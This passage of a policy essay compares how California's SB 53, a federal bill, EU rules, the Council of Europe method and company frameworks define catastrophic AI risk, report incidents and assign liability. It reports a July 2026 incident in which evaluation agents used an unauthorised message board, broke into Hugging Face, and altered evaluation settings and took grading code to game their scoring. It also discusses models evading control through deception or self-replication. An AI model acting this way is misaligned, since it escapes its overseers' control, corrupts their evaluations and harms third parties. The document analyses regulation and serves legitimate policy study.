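| FRONTIER Act, text of July 2026 | More than 50 | Over $1 billion, not counting lost share value | As in SB 53, plus help with cyber weapons |

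"Comparable severity", which was removed from every later version, is the only phrase in the table that might cover a grave harm without requiring a number of deaths or a dollar amount of damage. A lawyer could have argued that it covered a faction's use of AI to take permanent power, since that harms public security. The company's lawyer would have replied that nobody could tell in advance what the phrase included, which is a serious objection when the state can block a product or seek penalties.

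SB 53 became narrower between July and September 2025, although lowering its threshold from 100 to 50 made it look stricter. The July draft added up the harm from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law counts only harm from a single incident. The final law also dropped the draft's coverage of models that helped people carry out cyberattacks. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the law.

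### What California's definition requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the listed amount of harm. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

The law sets no probability threshold for a material risk. Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities, so the company makes the first judgment about its own product. The International Law Commission was more concerned that operators would underestimate risk, and it judged risk by what a properly informed observer would foresee. A court may apply the same standard because California's law uses the word "foreseeable", but only after someone has challenged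 the company.

The model does not have to be the only cause. If a terrorist gets expert help from it with one difficult step in making a nerve agent, the model may have contributed materially even though the terrorist did everything else.

"The death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" most naturally means the combined total, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would be enough, but exactly 50 deaths would not. The law does not define a serious injury. Property can be tangible or intangible, which presumably includes data as well as buildings. The federal text adds that property does not include the lost value of shares. Suppose a rogue model does $50 million of damage to a company's systems, and the company's market value falls by $3 billion when the news comes out. Only the $50 million would count under the federal text. California's law has no such exclusion, so lawyers there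 could argue over whether the $3 billion counts too.

The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model caused ten unconnected accidents that each killed 20 people, none would pass the threshold, despite the 200 deaths. A fraud that took $200 from each of ten million people would cost $2 billion, but it is unclear whether that is one incident or ten million. Under the July 2025 draft, it would almost certainly have counted as one scheme.

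The incident must involve one of three things:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves a gap. If criminals direct a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients die, the model has acted under human oversight and has not evaded its user's control, so the risk of such an attack isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The same attack would count if the criminals had let the model run by itself. The federal text partly closes this gap by adding cyber weapons to the first item. It also replaces "expert-level" help with help that is "not publicly available".

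SB 53 also has three exclusions. The first covers information that anyone could find in substantially similar form outside an AI model, such as in a chemistry textbook. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military strike that used a frontier model wouldn't count, regardless of how many people it killed. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

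SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also forbids false statements about these risks, but it does not require a company that finds a catastrophic risk to stop developing or releasing the model. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, favours the RAISE Act as New York first passed it, because that version also prohibited companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks.

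ARI also objects that SB 53 is hard to update. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year to the definitions of the models and developers covered, but doesn't require it to review the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds or the three causes. The July 2026 federal text similarly lets an official raise the computing power, revenue and spending thresholds that decide which companies are covered, but not change the amount of harm. The harm figures could become outdated, as those for an extraordinary nuclear occurrence have since 1968.

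### Which incidents companies must report

The figure of 50 people mainly concerns harm that might happen. For events that have already happened, SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". A developer must report one to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

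| Event | SB 53, draft of July 2025 | SB 53, as enacted | FRONTIER Act, text of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights | Counts | Counts only if it results in death or bodily injury | Counts |
| Loss of control of a model | Counts if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Counts only if it causes death or bodily injury | Counts |
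| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour | Counts | Counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Counts | Counts | Counts |

Under the enacted law, a single broken arm can be enough to require a report, which is a much lower threshold than 50 deaths. But this lower threshold counts only injuries. If a model escapes and wipes a city's property records without injuring anyone, the developer may have nothing to report unless the damage exceeds $1 billion.

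The same gap exists when a model spreads. If a thief publishes the weights of a model that can help design a virus, SB 53 does not clearly require a report until someone has been hurt. By then, officials can do little about the copies. The July 2025 draft and the federal text count the theft itself. European rules also count some incidents without an injury, such as serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

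Requiring an injury is especially odd in a law whose main purpose is to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing information for later laws. But much of the most useful information is likely to come from near misses, in which something goes badly wrong but nobody is hurt. European chemical regulators recognised this when they asked member states to report instructive near misses.

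### The break-in at Hugging Face

The definition was first seriously tested in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' hacking skills and believed it had isolated them from one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

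On 19 July, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). A lawyer interviewed in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) called the scale and sophistication of the Hugging Face incident shocking even by the standards of AI safety research.

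The attack resembles two of the three causes in California's definition of catastrophic risk. It was a cyberattack that no person was directing, and the agents had evaded their developer's control. Yet *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's page introducing her bill to amend SB 53, says it is "unclear" whether this or any other incident of the past year met the reporting threshold.

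Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident probably do not apply. Two of them, loss of control and theft of weights, require an injury, and there are no reports that the agents injured anyone. The third is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which most naturally means harm on the scale in the definition, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. A lawyer could argue that any harm from a risk of that kind counts, but that would make the separate rule on loss of control, which requires an injury, almost pointless.

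The main doubt is about the remaining kind, deception. A prosecutor would point to the secret message board and the changed settings, and would argue that agents able to organise 700 copies of themselves for an attack plainly show a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could reply that the agents broke rules without deceiving anyone, or that this happened during an evaluation. The second reply may fail because the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skills isn't necessarily a test of whether agents will deceive the company running it.

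Most of this argument would not have arisen under the July 2026 federal text, because it counts any loss of control. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would probably also have covered the attack, since Hugging Face presumably had to spend money investigating and repairing its systems.

The public can't easily check what OpenAI told the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services only has to publish an anonymised summary each year, starting on 1 January 2027. Bauer-Kahan points out that much of what outsiders know about recent incidents therefore comes from companies' voluntary disclosures. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026, but that case is about inadequate safeguards.

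### Is 50 the right number?

In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a federal AI safety bill with the same threshold. Kyrylenko (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* in the conservative magazine The New American, objected by asking how many potential casualties it takes to make AI a catastrophic danger. The figure was already in California law through SB 53, which Anthropic had supported before the legislature passed it.

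The question is fair, but it makes the threshold sound more callous than it is. The threshold only determines when additional duties begin, and the ordinary laws on homicide, negligence and defective products still apply to deaths below it.

There is a reasonable case for starting those duties at a high, definite number. A model with hundreds of millions of users will almost certainly play a part in at least one death. If any such death counted as a catastrophe, a company's plan for preventing catastrophes would have to cover bad medical advice, faulty car repairs and dangerous recipes as well as engineered viruses. Staff might then spend less time on the viruses, and an agency that received thousands of reports could miss the important one.

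A number also gives companies clearer notice than "mass casualties" did. A company can still dispute a forecast of 60 deaths, but not whether 60 deaths would meet the threshold. Clear notice matters most when the law punishes a company or takes a product off the market.

However, a numerical threshold implies more precision than anyone can have about an event that has not happened. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use its model to release a pathogen this year. The developer can't know whether the release would kill five people or five million. It would have to plan for the worst outcomes whether the threshold was one death or 51, so the number hardly changes what it should do about biological weapons.

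The exact threshold matters more for accidents and crimes that are usually small. An agent that takes over a delivery robot might kill one person but is unlikely to kill 51. Under the current definition, a developer can leave that risk out of its framework even if such a death is quite probable. Yet a small accident may be the first sign that control over more capable agents is failing.

The list of causes matters as much as the number of deaths. If California kept its three causes and lowered the threshold to one death, fatal medical advice from a chatbot would still normally fall outside the definition, because it involves no weapon, none of the listed crimes and no loss of control. Keeping the list short would therefore remove much of the worry about trivial cases. The remaining cases would be unusual events, such as an autonomous cyberattack that kills a hospital patient, and a regulator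 would presumably want to hear about the first one.

Drafters could also set different thresholds for different purposes. A low threshold suits a duty to report, and a higher one suits a fine or a permanent ban. The July 2026 federal text partly separates the two, since it lists a loss of control as an incident even if no one is injured but keeps the 50-person threshold in its definition of catastrophic risk.

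It also adds a balancing test. Independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweighed it, given the probability and size of both. A model with a 1 percent chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths carries an expected loss of 100 lives. If doctors could use the model to save 500 lives, a simple calculation would favour releasing it. That calculation gives no extra weight to losses society could not recover from. The balancing test in the proposed crime of ecocide has a similar weakness.

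### One death: the California bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026 California's legislators introduced 21 bills on AI, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026), a republished CalMatters article by Kate Wolffe. One would add certain AI agents to the legal definition of weapons of mass destruction. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, is the main attempt to revise SB 53. It would lower the threshold from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, because, Bauer-Kahan said, "models move faster than we expected" (La, *Is one death from AI too many?*, 2026).

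AB 1 would also require companies to report the kind of loss of control seen in the summer of 2026. The reporting deadline would fall from 15 days to 24 hours, or to one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. Outside evaluators assigned by the state would work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses the bill, it would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure.

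The bill attaches much heavier consequences to its lower threshold. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. This seems to conflict with the idea that low thresholds suit mild duties, but officials can lift a suspension if it was a mistake, unlike a permanent ban. The company will still have lost time and money, and its customers may have lost a service they relied on. If officials wait for a death, however, copies of the model may already be impossible to recover. The argument for acting early is therefore strongest for a short order that officials must keep reviewing, and weaker for one with no end date.

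Wiener supports revising SB 53. Newsom's administration now recommends baseline safety standards and a "kill switch" for models. Both were in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, though he still says the veto was right at the time. The legislature begins work on the bills in January 2027. Congress could still override parts of them. Newsweek reports that a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it.

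AB 1 also treats recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, according to Mowshowitz's summary, and this may matter more than the change to the number. Ziosi describes recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI fully automates AI research and development, which could lead to an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in capability. This does not in itself kill anyone or destroy property, but the concern is that people might lose the ability to understand or stop what follows. The legislature would therefore be regulating a possible point of no return instead of waiting until people had been harmed.

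This resembles the European duty to report chemical escapes that harm nobody. But the automation of research is harder to measure than the weight of a chemical, because it happens gradually and people will still do some of the work for much of that time. A company could also say that its researchers remained in charge because they approved each new model, even if they no longer understood how it had been made.

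Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, focuses on something more measurable, which is how developers divide their computing power. Developers would publish monthly reports on the shares going to reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. The Office of Emergency Services could cap the computing power used for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. Becker argues that AI's "capabilities are outpacing our ability to control it" (quoted in White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*).

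Officials could use these powers because research was moving faster than the work on making it safe, without proving that a particular model would hurt a particular number of people. But computing power measures effort rather than danger. A company might find a much more efficient way to train models and improve them quickly while staying under the cap, or use its required share for safety work that achieved nothing. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 too, but would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it poorly or too aggressively.

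## European and international AI rules: severity and reversibility, 2024 to 2026

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines harm by kind, without numerical thresholds like California's 50 deaths or $1 billion. Some of its definitions also depend on whether the harm is reversible. The act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, so large American developers have to work with both approaches.

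### Adding uses to the high-risk list

The act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain products, and systems for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as marking exams, sorting job applications and assessing asylum claims. Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

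Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses to the list. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 7*, a new use must fall within an area that Annex III already covers and threaten health, safety or fundamental rights at least as much as the uses already listed. The Commission must weigh eleven criteria, including whether a person can override the system, whether the people affected can opt out, and how far the outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical solutions available.

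This criterion has less effect than it seems to. Under its final clause, outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens one of these, so the outcomes of almost every candidate will count as hard to reverse. The criterion treats an AI system's wrongful suspension of a family's benefits for a week the same as its wrongful return of an asylum seeker to a country where he is killed, if both affect fundamental rights.

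The clause does stop a company from arguing that a wrongful refusal hardly matters because an official can correct it later. But the Commission would have to use a different criterion, the intensity of the harm, to distinguish the week without benefits from the death.

### "Serious and irreversible" disruption

Article 3(49) defines the "serious incidents" that companies must report. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

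- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death is enough to make an event a serious incident, but a disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost almost all power, and engineers had restored nearly all of it by the next morning. AI did not cause that blackout. If it had, the disruption would probably not have counted, because it was reversible, but a single death resulting from it would have counted.

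The Commission explained how it reads "irreversible" in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), on which it took comments until November 2025. The signs of irreversibility include:

- Someone has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or replace specialised equipment that is not readily available.
- The incident has contaminated water, soil or air.
- Essential records, such as patient data or civil registries, are lost and nobody can reliably reconstruct them.
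- A critical point in a network, such as a rail junction or power substation, will take years to repair or replace.
- A satellite is lost, and replacing it will typically take years.

By this reading, a disruption can be "irreversible" even if engineers will eventually repair all the damage. A ruined substation counts if its replacement takes three years to arrive. This is a sensible way to make the word usable, but the draft applies it unevenly. It mentions years for the substation and the satellite but no period for contamination, so smoke that clears within a day would literally qualify.

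The entry for records could cover the wiping of a city's property records, which California's law may not cover if nobody is hurt. Under the draft guidance, the loss would be irreversible if nobody could reconstruct the records, whatever they were worth. The loss would still have to disrupt something that counts as critical infrastructure.

Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption, ten days to report a death and fifteen for most other incidents. The shortest deadline therefore applies where it is hardest to tell quickly whether the harm is permanent. To address this, the European Commission tells companies to send an initial report if they do not yet know whether the disruption is irreversible.

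Under the draft, property damage is serious if it leaves the property unfit for its intended purpose, and it should exceed 5 percent of the purchase price. Because the threshold is a percentage rather than a fixed sum, damage to a €400 wheelchair can qualify as well as damage to a €40 million bridge. Officials should also consider whether the property can be restored and whether it has cultural or historical importance.

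Although the entry on fundamental rights does not contain the word "serious", the Commission reads it as covering only significant interference with rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes people because of their ethnicity. A related category, the "widespread infringement", concerns breaches of EU law that harm people's collective interests in several countries. The draft's examples of those interests include "the functioning of democratic institutions". A widespread infringement also has the two-day deadline, but only if it meets the definition of a serious incident.

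The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, uses nearly the same list. Its definition of a serious AI incident also requires a disruption of infrastructure to be "serious and irreversible", but it adds harm to communities. The OECD defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could have caused harm, and an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The disaster definition depends on a society's ability to recover, not on a number of deaths, but it creates no legal duty.

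### What applies at the end of 2026

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the act through an amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Part of the act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Reporting of serious incidents involving high-risk systems (Article 73) | 2 August 2026 |
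| High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including Article 7 | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The duty to report incidents kept its original date, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*. It therefore took effect sixteen months before the rules that determine which Annex III uses are high-risk. Until those rules apply, a company could argue that it has no high-risk systems and therefore has nothing to report.

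The duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, are further along. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response.

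OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required it to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the act required a report of this incident but might not require a report of the next one. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the act required this report.

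The definition could support either view of whether a report was due. There were no reported injuries and no sign of permanent disruption to critical infrastructure, so a lawyer arguing that it was due would have to show serious harm to property or a breach of a law that protects fundamental rights. A breach of data protection law might be enough if the agents had reached personal information. The Commission's draft guidance does not settle the matter, because it covers only high-risk systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out that developers of the most capable general-purpose models report under a separate provision, Article 55.

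### Systemic risk and the code of practice

Article 55 applies to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), such a risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale to the products and services that use the model. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from foreseeable harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The act presumes that a model is this advanced if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

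The EU AI Act's phrase "the society as a whole" could cover almost anything, including a loss that kills nobody, so developers can't test a model for such harm until someone defines it more specifically. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, July 2025), written by independent experts, does this. Companies may comply with the act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

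Appendix 1 of the code's Safety and Security chapter takes three essential characteristics of a systemic risk from the act. It then adds six contributing ones, which make it more likely that a risk is systemic:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the number of people the model reaches.
- It can materialise faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other risks.
- It is difficult or impossible to reverse.
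- A small number of people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The code defines the fifth to include both permanent changes and those that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate". This reversibility test is better than most in older laws because it covers changes that could be reversed in theory but not in practice. It also applies to any "persistent changes", not just to damaged land or buildings.

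But a risk can be systemic without being hard to reverse, and reversibility matters mostly when a company is identifying its risks. When the company estimates the size of each risk, the code only requires it to consider probability and severity. A careful company would treat permanence as part of severity, though the code doesn't require this.

Signatories must always assess four risks. Three concern help with weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The fourth is loss of control, which the code defines as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This can happen without any deaths or damage, so the definition covers a point of no return as well as the damage that might follow it.

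The model that has spread fits those words, since nobody can switch off its copies. However, the code's examples of how people might lose control, such as deception and self-replication, all concern the model's behaviour, not a thief's. The code deals with theft separately. Companies must protect their models' weights and, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The code counts stolen weights as such a breach, whereas California counts a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

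If a company decides to publish a model's weights, its duty to protect them ends. Before publishing, it must find the model's risks acceptable. If it later decides they are not, the code requires it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, but nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded. Publishing weights is one of the few irreversible steps a developer takes deliberately, yet the code sets no higher standard of proof for it.

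The code also mentions "risks from concentration of power" and risks to democratic processes. These are only examples for a company to consider when it lists its model's possible risks, and it can conclude that the model does not pose them. A company is unlikely to volunteer that its own growing power is a systemic risk.

Signatories set their own limits. They divide each of the four risks into measurable tiers of capability, decide which tiers are acceptable and add a safety margin for uncertainty. They may continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable by these criteria. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that objects to how much depends on companies' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

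### The Council of Europe's four scores

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind the new convention on environmental crime, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty opened for signature that September, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. It needed five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to take effect.

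Article 5 of the convention requires governments to take measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. Few other binding texts come as close to describing a permanent hold on power. However, governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and a faction that controlled a government would probably claim that its surveillance was such an activity.

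Under Article 16, governments must have AI risks assessed according to their "severity and probability". In November 2024 a Council of Europe committee adopted HUDERIA, a non-binding method for doing this. Assessors study an AI system's context, consult the people it may affect, rate its possible impacts and plan how to reduce them. They rate each impact by its scale (how grave it is for each person), scope (how many people it affects), probability and reversibility.

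In a hypothetical country with 2 million registered voters, officials use an AI system to find people who have moved away and remove them from the electoral roll. They expect it to remove 1 percent of voters, or 20,000 people, by mistake. The scores below run from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst. The scale and the scores are invented for this example.

| Variable | Removal two weeks before an election, without notice | Removal 90 days before, with a letter to each person |
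|---|---|---|
| Scale | 3: an eligible person cannot vote | 3: the same |
| Scope | 3: about 20,000 people | 2: perhaps 2,000 people who miss the letter |
| Probability | 4: some mistakes are almost certain | 4: the same |
| Reversibility | 4: nobody can cast the lost vote afterwards | 2: officials can restore a name in minutes if the voter complains in time |
| Total | 14 | 11 |

The software and its error rate are the same in both columns. Officials made the harm easier to reverse by changing the timetable. An assessor who asked only how many mistakes the system makes and how bad they are might not think of this. American federal law already has such a rule, which normally requires states to finish systematic removals from the voter rolls at least 90 days before a federal election.

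The example also shows two weaknesses in the method. Counting only the people removed understates the scope if the winning party's majority is 5,000 votes, because the mistakes may then have decided who governs all 2 million voters. The method also relies on assessors remembering to include harm to democracy, which HUDERIA covers as well as harm to individuals.

The other weakness is adding the scores together. An AI system with a small chance of giving a faction permanent control of the country might score 4 for scale, 4 for scope, 1 for probability and 4 for reversibility, a total of 13. That is lower than the 14 for the badly timed removals, even though the country would recover from those at the next election.

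Assessors can avoid this result by separately reviewing any impact with the worst reversibility score. The United Nations' 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights contain a similar rule. They define the severity of a harm by its scale, scope and "irremediable character". Under the principles, companies that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe and those that would become irremediable if the response were delayed.

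### How companies define severe harm

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks stating which severe risks they considered intolerable, and governments left it to the companies to define "severe".

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI gives a capability its closest monitoring only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

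- **Plausible:** there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can test for the capability.
- **Severe:** the harm could reach the stated amount.
- **Net new:** people could not already cause the harm without advanced AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm immediately, or could not prevent it once the process had started because no feasible remedy exists.

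The last criterion covers harms a company must prepare for in advance because it will have no chance to correct its mistake. If an AI model slowly put millions of people out of work, the cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. But governments would have years to respond, so OpenAI could leave that risk to other policies. A pandemic virus meets the criterion because nobody can withdraw it after release. Meta had used almost the same wording for this criterion in its own framework two months earlier.

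OpenAI's test requires all five criteria to be met, including one on the amount of harm. A permanent hold on power would therefore fail the test if nobody died and the economy kept working, even though it is about as irremediable as a harm can be. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category under the framework and left it to its other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. That framework describes dangerous capabilities in words and sets no threshold for deaths.

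Definitions like these used to be voluntary. California's law now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and signatories of the European code must also follow theirs. A company can't use its own definition to escape the legal one. If a model might help someone kill 500 people, the risk is below OpenAI's "thousands" but far above California's threshold of 50, so OpenAI must address it under California's law. OpenAI must also assess the risk of manipulation, because the European code requires every signatory to do so.

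Some companies have responded by separating their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. This separation lets a company promise more voluntarily than it would accept as a legal duty, but makes it harder for outsiders to know which promises a regulator can enforce.

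Companies also have a reason to word their commitments less precisely when those commitments have legal force. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to stop training at a particular test score than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. The European code limits this vagueness by requiring measurable tiers for its four compulsory risks. For any other risk, including concentration of power, a company may use less exact criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

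## Who pays for an AI catastrophe: liability proposals, 2023 to 2026

The AI laws of California and the European Union mostly require companies to assess, reduce and report risks. Other laws determine who pays after a disaster. In the United States, this is mainly tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Scholars and legislators have proposed several ways to make AI developers pay, but liability works worst for the largest losses.

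### Why ordinary liability fails

Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion and must pay for any damage it causes until its money runs out. Each row of the table describes a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening. The largest loss, $10 trillion, equals a million deaths at $10 million each. US agencies typically use a somewhat higher figure per death when they value the lives a regulation would save.

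| Size of the loss | Expected loss to everyone | Expected cost to the company | Share the company can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | None |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | None |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 90 percent |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $1 billion | 99 percent |

In the last row, the company can ignore $99 billion of a $100 billion expected loss. A safety measure that cost $5 billion and halved the chance of the disaster would save the world $50 billion on average, but it would save the company only $500 million, so the shareholders would lose money by paying for it. Even a company worth $1 trillion could ignore 90 percent of the loss.

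Managers may still be careful, because the disaster would harm them too. But Trout expects the developers that most underestimate the risk to be the most successful, a form of what economists call the winner's curse.

Insurance fills only part of the gap. Insurers, including some at Lloyd's of London, have started developing cover for AI risks such as chatbot errors. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains that private insurance works best when the risk is foreseeable, liability is simple and the harm is limited. A catastrophe meets none of these conditions. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Platkin LLP filed for groups suing Anthropic and other developers, says Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

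If an AI disaster kills nearly everyone or destroys the government, no court will be able to award damages and there may be few people left to sue, so a company that foresees this outcome has no reason to fear being sued for it.

### Punitive damages in smaller cases

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He wants courts to charge developers for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

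Weil proposes two main changes to American law. The first is strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which are already subject to strict liability in American law. Under a negligence rule, a victim usually has to identify a precaution the company should have taken, which is difficult if nobody yet knows how to make the technology safe.

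The second change concerns punitive damages, which courts add to compensation, normally to punish malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would use them to make the company account for expected harm it could otherwise ignore.

Suppose the same $100 billion company releases a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 million, of which the company counts only $1 million. The model also has a 5 percent chance of first causing a smaller accident of the same kind, such as an agent escaping its controls and doing $20 million of damage. A court would then award the victims $20 million in compensation and $1.98 billion in punitive damages. At a 5 percent chance, the punitive award has an expected cost of $99 million, which equals the amount the company had ignored.

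That punitive award would be 99 times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so adopting the plan would require overcoming that limit as well as changing state law.

The calculation also fails when the risk is very large. If the chance of disaster is the original 1 percent and the chance of a smaller accident first is 50 percent, the punitive award would have to be $198 billion, about twice the company's value. According to Harvard (2026), which hosted a talk by Weil, his plan therefore also requires developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

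A more practical worry is that companies would learn to prevent the smaller accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. For instance, a developer might train its agents never to touch a hospital's computers but not fix whatever makes them evade control. In a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and proposes basing punitive damages on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A court would then award high punitive damages when an agent had escaped its controls, but little or nothing when a chatbot had given someone a bad recipe.

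This improves the incentive but gives the court a very hard question. The judge or jury would have to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, on which experts disagree by large factors, and how much one safety measure would change it. In the example above, if the jury believed the risk was 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, the punitive award would fall from $1.98 billion to $198 million. And if a model behaved well until it caused a catastrophe, no earlier case would reach a court.

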